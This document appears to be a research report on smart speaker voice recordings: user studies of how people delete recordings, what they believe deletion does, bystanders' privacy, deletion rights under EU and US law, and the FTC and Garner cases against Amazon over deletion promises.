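Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018), in *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, interviewed 17 smart speaker users in the summer of 2017, after each had kept a diary for a week. They also interviewed 17 people who had considered buying a speaker and decided against it, eight because of privacy. Fifteen of the users knew they could look through a log of their recordings, but only one had deleted any. The log is meant to give the account holder control, but it can also reduce other people's privacy. One user checked it to see what house sitters had asked for, and another liked to replay their children's questions.

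Some users wanted something like a browser's incognito mode, so they could tell the speaker not to save anything for the next few hours. This would help people who know in advance that a request is sensitive, but it wouldn't help with a false wake at any other time.

*Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers in February 2019. The team wrote a browser extension that fetched owners' stored recordings and showed them five at random, so they were judging real examples. Only 48% of the owners knew that the companies kept recordings indefinitely, and 56% didn't know they could review them.

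Owners accepted storing 91% of the recordings for a week and 58% for a year, but found permanent storage unacceptable for 47%. Nearly two thirds wanted companies to delete recordings after a fixed period, and the median period they chose was 28 days. They would have deleted 26% of the recordings they reviewed. Many saw no reason to keep them, while others mentioned accidental recordings, children or guests.

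The owners judged more than 10% of the recordings to be unintentional, compared with about 1% in the Garner evidence. The 10% includes noise and television, and an owner may recognise mistakes that a company's software misses. But the sample was small and the software is now old, so this is only weak evidence that Amazon's figure is too low.

Both studies predate the 2019 news reports about human review, and more owners may have learned since then that companies keep recordings.

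### Three deletion tasks

The best evidence on whether people can use the controls comes from a more recent study, *Erasing the Echo* (Cheng and Ramokapane, 2025). The researchers interviewed 20 people in person at a university, ten Alexa users and ten Google Home users. One had to leave before the tasks. The researchers gave each of the other 19 a speaker and a paired phone, and asked them to delete voice recordings, delete the transcripts, and reset the speaker to its factory settings while describing their thinking.

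For the first task, 13 people began by talking to the speaker, and only four of them succeeded on the first attempt. When one participant said "Alexa, delete voice recordings", Alexa did unrelated things such as playing music. Alexa accepts spoken deletion requests only if the user has turned that feature on in the settings, and none of the Alexa participants checked that setting. Most people whose spoken request failed switched to the phone app. About 16 of the 19 eventually deleted the recordings, though the paper's counts vary slightly between sections.

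One Google user looked for recordings under "Activity" in the app, which seemed the logical place, but they were on a website that the user could reach only through the privacy settings. An Alexa user found two categories in the app, "Review Voice History" and "Review Activity History", that appeared to contain the same data.

The second task partly tested understanding, because deleting a recording on these devices also deletes its transcript. Fifteen participants didn't realise that they had already deleted the transcripts, and 11 hadn't known that the companies stored text. One participant asked Google Home to delete the transcripts of their interaction history, and it replied that it couldn't find anything related to them. A user could easily conclude from that answer that no transcripts exist.

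Amazon's option not to save recordings works differently, because Amazon still keeps the transcripts for 30 days. A customer who learns how one control works may wrongly assume the other works the same way.

For the third task, ten participants expected a factory reset to erase all stored data. One wondered whether it would affect only the speaker or their whole Amazon account. Since the companies store recordings in the customer's account, resetting only the speaker presumably leaves them there. Someone who resets an Echo before selling it may think they have deleted years of recordings when they have only cleared the device.

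Most participants were students and most were in their twenties, so they probably found the apps easier than the average owner would. One participant who normally left such things to their son couldn't delete the transcripts by either method. The study also can't show how many people would try to delete anything at home, because the researchers told everyone to do it.

### What participants thought deletion does

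Cheng and Ramokapane asked what happens to data after someone deletes it. The table compares some of the answers with the companies' terms described earlier.

| Belief | Participants | The companies' terms |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion is complete and permanent | 12 | Amazon may keep copies attached to feedback, records of purchases and trained models |
| Somebody could recover deleted data | 8 | Possible for some copies, but customers can't check |
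| The company's staff can still see it | 9 | Google keeps human-reviewed Gemini chats for up to three years, even after deletion |

The 12 people who thought deletion was permanent were too confident, and the eight who doubted it were closer to the truth. One of the eight pointed to a deleted music file that Amazon's support staff had restored, but this example is misleading because a company may treat voice recordings differently from music files.

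People have similar doubts about chatbots. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) analysed users' posts and found a common belief that companies only hide deleted data from the user. Deleted data can also remain by accident. *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant for people with memory problems. Early versions stored each memory in three separate databases, and if a deletion failed in one, the assistant could still retrieve the "deleted" memory. The team moved everything into one database so that a single operation would remove all the copies. This case makes users' suspicion more reasonable, though it isn't evidence about Amazon or Google.

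### What participants asked for

Sixteen of Cheng and Ramokapane's participants expected more information about a deletion request, such as a notice that it had succeeded. Some wanted to know what the company had deleted, whether the deletion was immediate and whether it could be reversed. A notice would help people who can't tell whether Alexa recognized their request. But it wouldn't prove that the company had erased every copy, so people who distrust the company would have little reason to believe it.

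Eleven participants wanted a better app or website, and nine wanted clearer spoken instructions. A few suggested explaining deletion when people first set up the speaker. One Google user asked for automatic deletion after a period such as 18 months. Malkin and colleagues note that Google had introduced that option in 2019, so the problem was that the user didn't know about it.

Others suggested a recycle bin for restoring things they had deleted by mistake. Cheng and Ramokapane support this idea. They also want better deletion by voice, partly because it would help people who live with the registrant but can't use the registrant's app, including victims of domestic abuse. These two proposals could conflict, because if a victim deletes a recording by voice and it goes into a recycle bin in the abuser's account, the abuser can restore it. A short delay before permanent deletion, with no way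 to listen to the recording, would be safer, though less useful to someone who can't remember what they deleted.

### Attitudes to training and to other people's devices

Malkin and colleagues found that smart speaker owners in 2019 accepted companies using 74% of the recordings to improve the assistant. They objected to the manufacturer using the recordings for promotional offers for 49% of them, and to other companies doing so for 65%. They objected to quality checks by a human for 31% of the recordings and by a computer for 15%. *Privacy and Smart Speakers*, a survey of Echo and Google Home users in the UK, found that they worried most about third parties such as contractors listening to recordings.

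"Improving the assistant" covers more than training, and people may feel differently about training now that companies build general-purpose AI models. The recent evidence is mostly about text. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), 17 interviewees believed that chatbot companies used their conversations for purposes such as training models and personalisation. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) collected complaints from social media, including one from a person who tried to opt out of training and had to supply screenshots showing that the company's models had their personal information. These complaints show what can go wrong but not how common the objection is, because people who are content with training rarely post about it.

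There is less evidence about being recorded by somebody else's device. Jawaid and colleagues surveyed 50 people about an assistant that would listen to conversations with consent. Although 92% were at least slightly concerned about it storing their conversations, 64% answered "yes" or "maybe" when asked whether they would use one themselves. Some of those people might still object to a colleague having one.

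Speaker owners in Malkin and colleagues' study were more protective of some bystanders than of themselves. When asked what they would like a filter to stop the speaker from saving, 15.5% mentioned children and 5.8% mentioned guests. One owner was shocked to hear their son's voice in a recording. But these are owners' opinions about what other people would want, and the guests themselves might answer differently.

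### Why few people delete recordings

There is fairly good evidence that some owners don't mind having their recordings stored. In Malkin and colleagues' survey, 28 of the 116 owners knew they could delete recordings, and 19 of those had never done it. All 19 said they had nothing they needed to delete. This is believable, since most requests to a speaker are for things like music and timers.

The same survey also shows that some owners didn't delete recordings because they didn't know they could. Only nine people had ever deleted one, which is 8% of all the owners but 32% of those who knew it was possible. If all the owners had known and had deleted recordings at that same rate, four times as many would have done so. The true effect of telling people would probably be smaller, because someone who wants to delete a recording is more likely to find out how. But after reviewing their own recordings,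 45% of owners said they would delete at least one, and almost a quarter planned to protect their privacy in some way because of what they had learned from the survey.

Even owners who know about deletion may not think it's worth the effort. The median owner in the survey had 1,850 stored interactions. An owner who wanted to delete only false wakes from the average device in the Garner figures would have to find two or three among 240 recordings every month. Deleting everything is quicker, but it also removes recordings the owner might want, and one owner thought Alexa performed worse afterwards.

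Some people do mind but have given up. One user in Lau and colleagues' study had looked for more private alternatives to big companies' services and found it "just too much to fight". Nine of Cheng and Ramokapane's participants thought the company's staff could still see data after it was deleted, which gives them less reason to delete anything. Better instructions wouldn't help these people much, because their objection is that they can't trust or verify what the company does.

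*Survey on Smart Home Users' Security and Privacy Perceptions and Actions* (Haney, Acar and colleagues, 2025) reports a US government survey of 401 smart-home users in February 2022, 79 of whom answered about voice assistants. People rated voice assistants as the least secure and private of five kinds of device, and felt less able to protect them. Across all five kinds, the most common answer about obstacles to protecting devices was that there were none, because people were satisfied with what they had already done. Others said they didn't understand enough about privacy or that manufacturers didn't offer the options.

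Low use of a control can also be hard to interpret when not everyone could use it. According to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*, fewer than 0.03% of customers used the setting that Amazon removed in 2025, but most customers couldn't have turned it on. Even if only one in 20 could have, the share of those customers who did would be under 0.6%, so limited availability probably doesn't fully explain the low use. But the figure doesn't show whether customers who left the setting off didn't want it or had never heard of it.

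### Defaults and automatic deletion

Automatic deletion removes most of the effort, so people's response to it is better evidence of what they want. In Malkin and colleagues' survey, 78% said they would probably turn it on if they could choose how long recordings were kept, compared with the 8% who had deleted anything by hand. But agreeing to a free feature in a survey is easier than finding it in an app, so the share who would actually turn it on is almost certainly lower.

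To find out why customers don't delete their recordings, a company could give a random half of them a plain notice with a button that deletes everything more than a month old, then compare how much the two groups delete. If many people press the button, ignorance or inconvenience had been stopping them. If few do, they may not mind the company keeping their recordings, or they may not believe the button works, so the company would also need to ask some of them why.

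A second experiment could vary the default for new customers, starting some with permanent storage and others with automatic deletion after 28 days. Everyone would have the same easy way to switch. If almost nobody switched in either group, the number of people using each setting would mainly reflect the company's choice of default. If many people left permanent storage but few left automatic deletion, that would be good evidence that customers prefer deletion and that the current default hides that preference.

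Apple and Amazon already have some relevant figures, because Siri saves audio only if users opt in and Alexa saves it unless they opt out. If few people change either setting, Amazon can't treat its customers' inaction as approval of saving audio without treating the inaction of Apple's customers as disapproval. The two companies' customers may differ, so an experiment that varied the default within one company would be more convincing.

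Google's first automatic deletion option offered a choice of 3 or 18 months, but 49% of the owners in Malkin and colleagues' study wanted a limit shorter than 3 months. Owners who ignore such an option may want faster deletion rather than permanent storage.

### People missing from the samples

Most of these studies recruited people who already had a speaker. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about a third of US adults said they had one, so studies of owners leave out most adults, including those who refused to buy a speaker because of privacy concerns. Malkin and colleagues also required participants to install a browser extension, which may have put off the most cautious owners.

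Owners' views are still the right evidence for choosing an owner's default settings, but they are much weaker evidence for how long a company should keep recordings of guests. Malkin and colleagues surveyed only people who controlled the device, and a quarter of those would have been uncomfortable with others in their household reviewing their recordings. The researchers expected more concern among people who live with a speaker but don't control it. Those people may also delete less because they often can't access the log, so their inaction isn't evidence that they don't mind.

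## What the law lets people delete

The delete button is in the registrant's account, so a bystander who wants a recording erased without the registrant's help needs a law that lets them ask the company directly.

Suppose a guest says over dinner, "It taught me a lesson, finding out I had diabetes." The host's speaker mistakes "a lesson" for "Alexa", as happened in Schönherr and colleagues' tests, and records the next eight seconds. Software transcribes the remark, a reviewer corrects the transcript, and engineers use the clip to train a speech model. A month later, the host notices the recording in the app and tells the guest, who wants the company to erase every copy.

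The guest's options depend mostly on where the dinner took place.

| Law | Who can demand deletion | What it covers | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (European Union) | Anyone whose data a company holds | Recordings, transcripts and voiceprints | Covers training copies, and models that still contain personal data |
| COPPA (United States) | A parent of a child under 13 | Data that a company collected online from the child | Parents can refuse further use |
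| California's privacy law | Any California resident | Data that a company collected from that person | Covers training copies, with exceptions for some internal uses |
| Illinois's biometric law | Nobody, but companies must destroy data on a schedule | Voiceprints | No separate rule |
| US recording-consent laws | Nobody, but people can sue | Conversations recorded without the required consent | Federal law bans knowingly using illegal recordings |

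### The European right to erasure

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to have personal data that a company holds about them deleted, whether or not they have an account. Article 17 lists six grounds for using this right. One is withdrawing consent, which a guest who never consented cannot do. The guest could instead argue that the company no longer needs the recording, or object to its use, but their best ground is that the company never had the right to process it.

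The EDPB guidelines on voice assistants support the guest on this point. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, for each thing it does with personal data, and the board considers it "highly unlikely" that an accidental activation could count as valid consent. The board also says companies should use the data of people without accounts only to carry out their requests. That would rule out training on a guest's question about the weather, even if the guest asked it deliberately.

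The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists exceptions to Article 17, including freedom of expression, legal obligations and public health. Others cover legal claims and scientific research. Improving a commercial product isn't on the list. A company might describe its speech work as research, but it would have to show that erasing the data was likely to make the research impossible or seriously impair it. It could hardly show this for an eight-second recording of dinner conversation.

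The company normally has a month to respond to the guest. It must also pass the request on to anyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB warns that a request to one company doesn't automatically cover data that another company controls independently. If the false wake opened an outside developer's app, the guest might have to write to the developer too.

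A guest can't use the GDPR to make a host delete anything, because the regulation exempts purely personal or household activities. This matters mainly for continuous-listening devices, where the only surviving copy may be a transcript or summary that the host controls.

Companies also have duties that apply even if nobody complains. They must use data only for the purposes they collected it for, and keep it no longer than those purposes require. The EDPB states that keeping voice data until users ask for its deletion breaks the second rule. Alexa's default of saving recordings until the customer deletes them seems to be this practice, if Amazon applies it in Europe. The EDPB's guidelines aren't binding, but the regulators who wrote them also enforce the GDPR. An automatic time limit protects a guest who never learns about the recording better than a right to request deletion, which the guest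 wouldn't know to use.

### Finding the right recording

A company can refuse the guest's request if it can't tell which recordings contain their voice. Article 11 of the GDPR doesn't require a company to collect extra data just to identify people who make requests. The right applies again if the guest supplies enough information to identify themselves.

Deleting a guest's recording is easy if the host cooperates. The guest gives the date, the time and roughly what they said, and the company finds the clip in the host's account. If the host refuses, the company has to decide whether to erase something from a customer's account at a stranger's request. It could ask the guest to read a few sentences aloud and compare voiceprints, but that would require the guest's explicit consent and leave the company with a much clearer sample of their voice than the one they wanted deleted.

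If a company has no legal basis for keeping a recording from a false wake, it doesn't need to know who is speaking before deleting it. It could accept a report from anyone who gives a time and an address, check whether anyone said the wake word, and delete the recording if no one did. The main risk is that someone might use this process to destroy a recording that another person needs, such as evidence of an assault. The company could reduce that risk by notifying the host and locking the recording for a few weeks before erasing it, though the notice could cause trouble for a guest who is afraid of the host.

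The copy in the training set is harder to find, because the company may have removed the link to the host's account. The company could still search its transcripts for the guest's words, and the phrase "a lesson, finding out I had diabetes" is probably unique. Article 11 doesn't make clear how much searching a company has to do.

### The trained model

Deleting a voice clip from a training set doesn't change models already trained on it. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), regulators can't assume that such a model is anonymous just because it consists of numbers. To claim that it is, the company has to show that the chance of anyone extracting a person's training data from the model, or obtaining it through ordinary queries, is insignificant.

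If the company can show this, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model, and the guest's deletion right covers only the stored copies. This is true even if the training was unlawful. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that the earlier violation shouldn't make later use unlawful if that use involves no personal data. The regulator can still fine the company for the training.

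If the model does contain personal data, the guest is in a stronger position. The lawyer Odia Kagan lists possible remedies ranging from a fine or a temporary restriction to erasing the whole training set or the model. Erasing the model goes further than the board's 2021 guidelines, which let a company keep its model when someone withdraws consent. Training done before the withdrawal was lawful, but the company never had permission to train on the dinner conversation.

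In practice, one guest is very unlikely to get a model destroyed. Regulators have to consider proportionality, and the guest's eight seconds of speech would be a tiny part of the training data. Removing particular data from a trained model can also be technically complex, as *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* points out. A complaint covering all the false-wake recordings in the training set would be more likely to succeed.

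The anonymity test gives companies some reason to train a model before checking whether doing so is legal, since they may be able to keep the model and just pay a fine. In the test's favour, a model that can't reveal anything about the guest does the guest little harm, and destroying it would mostly inconvenience other users. That should satisfy someone worried about exposure, but not someone who objects to a company profiting from their private conversation.

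### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon make it easier to train AI on personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other laws. One new article would confirm that a company can use personal data to develop and run AI under its "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Many companies already rely on this legal basis, but its use for training is disputed.

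Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that national governments explicitly opposed the new article in their draft of 15 April 2026. But on 21 October, the Council of the EU, in which the governments negotiate, agreed a position that includes a version of the article, Article 88bis. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

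None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must still adopt its own position and then negotiate with the Council. MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* describes a draft report from Parliament that would strengthen privacy protections. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, but that date may slip. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament paused its talks because of a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP.

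Critics and supporters disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls it a "digital expropriation" in which AI companies' profits would usually override privacy, including that of people who were never their customers. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) gives a milder reading, in which a company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people in the data, and people could object to any AI use of their data, whatever its legal basis. noyb replies that the article's safeguards already exist elsewhere in the GDPR, which is mostly right, although the current right to object doesn't cover every legal basis.

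A right to object protects the dinner guest much less than a consent requirement, which would stop the company from training on the clip until the guest agreed. Under a right to object, the company can train on the clip until the guest objects. The guest doesn't learn that the clip exists until a month after the dinner, when the model may already be finished.

However, the change may affect voice devices less than social media. A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent before a company stores or reads information on someone's device, and the EDPB applies this to microphone audio on a smart speaker. The company can skip consent only if it needs the audio to provide a service the user asked for. According to KIberblick, the Council wants to keep the consent rule and add a few exceptions for purposes such as security and audience measurement, but not for training speech models.

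A company could answer that it lawfully read the audio from the device to carry out a request, and that training is a later use of data on its own servers, which Article 88bis would allow. The EDPB has argued that companies can't use the GDPR to get around the directive like this, but it wrote that before anyone proposed the new article. A court might well accept the company's argument for ordinary requests, but the argument would be harder to accept for a false wake, because nobody made a request.

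The guest's remark also concerns their health, and the GDPR protects health data more strictly. The Council's text would allow such data in training sets only if it was there incidentally. A company that found it would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This would help the guest only if the company searched its recordings for health information, which would mean analysing everybody's speech more closely.

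Another proposed rule covers pseudonymised data, which has had names and other direct identifiers removed. Such data would no longer count as personal data when held by a third party that couldn't identify the people in it. The GDPR would still apply to contractors working on a company's behalf, so a firm that the speaker company hired to check transcripts wouldn't be exempt, but one that bought them to train its own model might be. A firm that bought audio would find it harder to show that it couldn't identify anyone, because software recognises voices so well.

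### Children's recordings in the United States

The United States has no general federal right to deletion, so an adult guest in a state without a privacy law may have no way to demand it.

If the guest was nine years old, a parent might have a claim under the rule that implements the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The rule protects children under 13 and treats an audio file of a child's voice as personal information. Parents can have the company delete their child's data at any time and can refuse further use of it, which should keep a stored recording out of future training. The FTC, which enforces the rule, tells companies to erase copies in backups and separate databases too.

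The rule applies to services aimed at children and to companies that actually know they are collecting a child's data. An Echo with a child's profile should qualify. With an ordinary speaker, the company may not know that a child was at the table until the parent writes in. The letter is decent evidence that the company knows from then on, though the company could ask for proof that the writer is the child's parent and that the voice is the child's.

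The FTC amended the rule in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. They can no longer keep children's data indefinitely and must publish a written policy stating why they need the data and when they will delete it. The amended rule also explicitly protects voiceprints. The FTC had proposed covering all data derived from a child's voice but dropped this from the final version, so a guess about a child's mood based on a recording isn't automatically covered.

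One of the amendments allows a company to collect a child's voice without a parent's consent, but only to respond to a specific request. The company must use the recording for nothing else and delete it immediately afterwards. A false wake doesn't fit this exception, because the child didn't ask for anything. Training doesn't fit it either, so a company that wants to train on children's speech needs a parent's consent. If it wants to give the recordings to another company to develop AI, the FTC expects it to get separate consent.

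These are the strictest US rules on keeping speech. But companies have a strong incentive to keep recordings of children, because children speak quite differently from adults and, as the FTC notes, the recordings are valuable for training. The rule doesn't mention models a company has already trained.

### California's exceptions

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask large companies to delete personal information that the company collected from them, even if they aren't customers. The act defines collecting to include receiving information passively, so it covers a dinner guest whose voice is recorded by the host's device. The company normally has 45 days to respond.

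The act has more exceptions than the GDPR, and three of them could apply to the recording. First, a company may keep information that it reasonably needs to find and fix errors in a product. A company could use this exception to keep a false wake for a while to adjust the detector, but using the recording to train a general speech model would be harder to justify.

The company may also keep information for internal uses that are "reasonably aligned with the expectations of the consumer", based on that person's relationship with it. This exception probably covers some training on a registrant's requests, especially if the company explained the training in its terms. It's a poor fit for the guest, who has no relationship with the company and didn't expect it to record anything.

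A less well-known exception, which may be more damaging, is that a deletion request doesn't cover information the company keeps on behalf of someone else. The company could argue that the recording in the app is part of the host's history, so only the host can delete it. But it can't argue this about the copy in its training set, which it keeps for itself. The guest may therefore have a better claim to have the training copy deleted, which they can't see, than the recording the host found.

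That claim is also weaker because California lets a company comply with a deletion request by de-identifying the information instead of erasing it, and doesn't require the company to re-link data it no longer holds in identifiable form. The guest's right doesn't apply to a properly de-identified training copy. The standard is fairly demanding, because the company must not be able to reasonably link the information to a person. A clear voice recording might fail it, and so might a transcript in which the guest says their name.

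Companies can also delay erasing backups until they next restore or use them. If a company wrongly refuses a request, the guest can't sue to enforce the deletion right and can only complain to the state's privacy agency or attorney general.

Since 2025, California's act has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". If the speech model could reproduce the guest's sentence, the guest could argue that the deletion right covers the model. The European test is similar, but the EDPB puts the burden on the company to show that its model is anonymous. A Californian guest would probably need evidence that the model could output what they said, and few people could produce such evidence.

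The state also has a law about voice recordings, but it covers only televisions. When manufacturers of internet-connected TVs collect recordings to improve voice recognition, they can't sell them or use them for advertising. They can still train on the recordings, and the law doesn't give people a right to delete them.

Virginia's privacy law, which many states have used as a model, lets people delete data that a company obtained about them from any source, so the guest wouldn't have to show that the company collected it from them. But the law doesn't restrict a company's use of data for internal research to improve its products, and a company would have a good argument that this includes training. Virginia's law therefore gives people more control than California's over ordinary storage, but probably less over training, which many people object to.

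### Voiceprints in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to destroy voiceprints even if no one asks them to. A company must destroy each voiceprint when it has served its original purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first, and must publish a schedule for doing so. The company also needs written consent before it collects a voiceprint.

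The act has been effective partly because people can sue under it. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* gives the damages as $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. It discusses a case against Amazon on behalf of about 1.2 million Illinois users of Alexa's Voice ID, which recognises who is speaking. The class includes only people for whom Amazon created a voiceprint.

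That limit probably excludes the dinner guest. Neither an ordinary recording nor a transcript is a voiceprint, even though software could make one from the recording. If the company never analyses the guest's voice to identify them, the Illinois act doesn't restrict how long the company keeps the clip or whether it uses the clip for training.

The guest might have a claim if the host uses Voice ID. To check whether the host is speaking, the software presumably has to turn the guest's voice into a list of numbers and compare it with the host's. The list may exist for only a fraction of a second, but the guest never consented to it. A company would reply that the list is a voiceprint only if the company uses it to identify the guest, and that the comparison showed only that the guest wasn't the host. The guest's lawyers would say that the act protects the voiceprint itself, whatever the result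 of the comparison. If courts accepted the guest's view, companies could hardly offer smart speakers that recognise their owners without first getting signed consent from every visitor.

A company that wanted to use a voiceprint to find a guest's recordings would also need the guest's written consent under the Illinois act.

### Consent to the recording

Laws against secret recording may help a guest even where the guest has no right to delete the recording. Under the federal Wiretap Act, recording a conversation is generally legal if one participant consents. About a dozen states, including California and Washington, require consent from all participants, at least for private conversations.

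In a one-party state, the company would argue that the host consented by accepting terms that mention accidental recordings. The guest could reply that the host agreed to use a speaker that waits for its wake word, not to have dinner recorded. If the host was in another room when the guest spoke, they weren't part of the conversation and couldn't have consented for anyone in it. The same problem arises when an Apple Watch summarises a conversation that its wearer isn't part of. In an all-party state, the host's consent isn't enough even if the host was part of the conversation.

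The federal law, like California's, covers only intentional recording, so the company's best defence is that it didn't mean to record the guest. The guest could reply that the company chose a detection threshold knowing it would produce false wakes at a fairly predictable rate. But intending to sell a product that sometimes makes mistakes seems different from intending to record this conversation, so the guest may have a stronger argument about how the recording was used afterwards. Federal law also prohibits people from using the contents of a conversation if they know, or have reason to know, that it was intercepted illegally. A reviewer who hears a private remark and no wake word has some reason to suspect this. But the guest would still have to prove that the original recording was illegal, so the company's defence of accident could defeat this claim too.

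If the guest wins, the usual remedy is money. California's recording law allows $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual damages if that is higher. The federal law allows $10,000 or more in many cases and lets a court order other relief, which could include deletion. Until the case ends, though, the company would have to keep the recording as evidence.

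## What regulators and courts found about deletion promises

A right to delete voice data does little for customers if companies don't erase what they say they have erased. An Alexa customer who deletes a recording in the app can't see whether a transcript remains in another database. Regulators and people who sue can demand a company's internal documents, so their cases are the best evidence of what happens after a customer deletes a recording.

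Much of that evidence is unproven. The US government alleged in 2023 that Amazon had broken its deletion promises, but Amazon settled before trial. In 2026 a judge in a private lawsuit assumed that Amazon had broken them, but only because the customers' claim would fail either way.

### The 2023 action against Amazon

The Department of Justice sued Amazon in May 2023 on behalf of the FTC and filed a proposed settlement at the same time. The government alleged that Amazon repeatedly assured customers they could delete their voice recordings, but kept some of the data for years and used it to improve Alexa.

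In a longer account of the complaint, the FTC says Alexa stored voice requests as both audio files and transcripts. When a customer asked for deletion, Amazon allegedly erased the files in some locations but kept transcripts in others, where it could still use them to develop products. For example, Amazon could have kept the transcript of a question about pregnancy tests after the customer deleted the recording.

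More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, which held their names, birth dates and genders and were linked to a parent's profile. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and that even then it kept transcripts and identifiers connecting them to the child's account. Those identifiers presumably made the transcripts easier for Amazon to find than recordings with no link to an account.

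Amazon said it kept the recordings to respond to commands, let parents review what was recorded and improve Alexa's speech recognition. Responding to a command takes a few seconds, and a parent who has asked for deletion no longer wants to review the recordings. That leaves speech recognition, for which children's recordings are especially useful. But the FTC's consumer protection director said the law doesn't let companies keep children's data forever for any reason, "and certainly not to train their algorithms".

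The complaint also covered location data from the Alexa app, which Amazon allegedly also deleted only in part. According to the FTC, Amazon discovered this problem in early 2018, first took corrective action in September 2019 and did not fully fix it until early 2022. The delay could mean that deleting data across a large company's systems is hard, or that Amazon gave it little priority. The FTC also alleged that for at least a year Amazon gave 30,000 employees access to voice recordings, many of whom had no business need for it.

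Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty, or about $31 for each child with a profile. It also agreed to delete inactive child accounts, tell users about the case and about its retention and deletion practices, and set up a privacy programme for location data.

The case settled, so no court tested the allegations. The FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law to bring a case, a much lower standard than proof. Still, the allegations deserve more weight than those in a typical private complaint because the FTC can demand documents before it sues. The allegations also include the dates of Amazon's failed repairs, which an outsider would be unlikely to know.

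### A deletion request that also stops training

The settlement's most unusual term bars Amazon from creating or improving "any data product" with voice information that a customer has asked it to delete. A deletion request therefore also excludes the data from model training.

Suppose a customer deletes a recording but a transcript survives in a forgotten database. Without this term, Amazon's engineers could later train a model on the transcript, and the customer would never know. The term makes that a violation of the order, even if the failure to delete was an honest mistake. It covers any data product, so Amazon couldn't avoid it by using the transcript for something other than Alexa. The term also makes leftover copies less valuable to Amazon, which removes one motive for keeping them.

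But the protection starts only when someone makes a request. In Malkin and colleagues' 2019 survey, 8% of speaker owners had ever deleted a recording, so a rule like this would leave most people's data available for training. It also doesn't help customers who want to keep their history but exclude it from training. Amazon has a separate control for that.

Compliance could also be difficult, because Amazon can only keep deleted speech out of a training set if it knows which recording each example came from. If it has removed the link to the customer's account, it may not be able to tell that an example must be excluded. Keeping the link until it is sure it has honoured any deletion request would be safest, but Amazon would then hold identifiable voice data for longer.

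In its summaries, the FTC doesn't mention any requirement, such as a model deletion order, that Amazon destroy models it had already trained on the data. If Amazon trained a model on a child's speech in 2019, the settlement as the FTC describes it lets Amazon keep the model but stops it from using the child's deleted recordings again.

Most evidence about whether Amazon has complied comes from its own terms. Deleting an Alexa recording is now supposed to delete the transcript too, which would fix the main problem in the complaint. But if Amazon has stored a copy of the transcript with a customer's feedback, that copy remains after the original is deleted. Whether Amazon may train on the copy depends on whether deleting the original counts as a request to delete both. Customers can't check any of this from the app, but an independent auditor could by comparing a sample of deletion requests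 with Amazon's databases and training sets.

### Customers' claims in Garner

The Garner lawsuit, which supplied the false-wake figures used earlier, began in June 2021. Registrants accused Amazon of deceiving them about what it did with their recordings, and people who lived with someone else's Alexa device accused the company of illegal wiretapping.

The FTC's case helped the plaintiffs get evidence. Their lawyers say in Labaton Keller Sucharow's *Garner v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026) that they asked for related documents after the 2023 settlement and the court ordered Amazon to hand over potentially millions. Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* reports that the judge later scolded Amazon for "improperly" using attorney-client privilege to withhold business documents. Since the plaintiffs drew on material from the FTC's case, their evidence of broken deletion promises may not be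 independent of the FTC's.

In July 2025 Judge Robert Lasnik let registrants across the country sue as a class under Washington state's Consumer Protection Act. On 31 March 2026, in the same order that contains the false-wake figures, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington dismissed their claim without a trial. These were its answers to the plaintiffs' main accusations:

| What Amazon allegedly hid or misrepresented | The court's answer |
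|---|---|
| False wakes, and the sound it records before the wake word | Amazon disclosed both |
| Keeping and reviewing recordings from false wakes | Disclosed since at least 2019; assumed misleading for part of the period |
| Keeping recordings indefinitely and using them to improve other services | Amazon disclosed both |
| Failing to delete audio on request, and keeping transcripts | Assumed misleading |
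| Letting hundreds of employees see the data | The plaintiffs identified no misleading statement |

When a company asks a judge to dismiss a claim before trial, the judge can assume that a disputed fact is true and ask whether the claim would then succeed. The court assumed that Amazon had broken its promise to erase recordings when customers asked. Neither that assumption nor the dismissal is a finding on whether Amazon kept the promise.

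The deletion claim failed because none of the named plaintiffs said they had ever tried to delete a recording, so a broken promise couldn't have injured them. Similarly, the complaint about human review failed because Amazon produced undisputed evidence that nobody had reviewed the false-wake recordings in the plaintiffs' accounts. These findings cover only the named plaintiffs, and other customers may have deleted recordings or had them reviewed.

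The plaintiffs had a better argument that false wakes before 2019 had injured them. They said Amazon had taken valuable voice data without paying for it, and the court assumed they could prove this loss. But they had no evidence that they had read the terms they called misleading, so they couldn't show that those terms had caused the loss.

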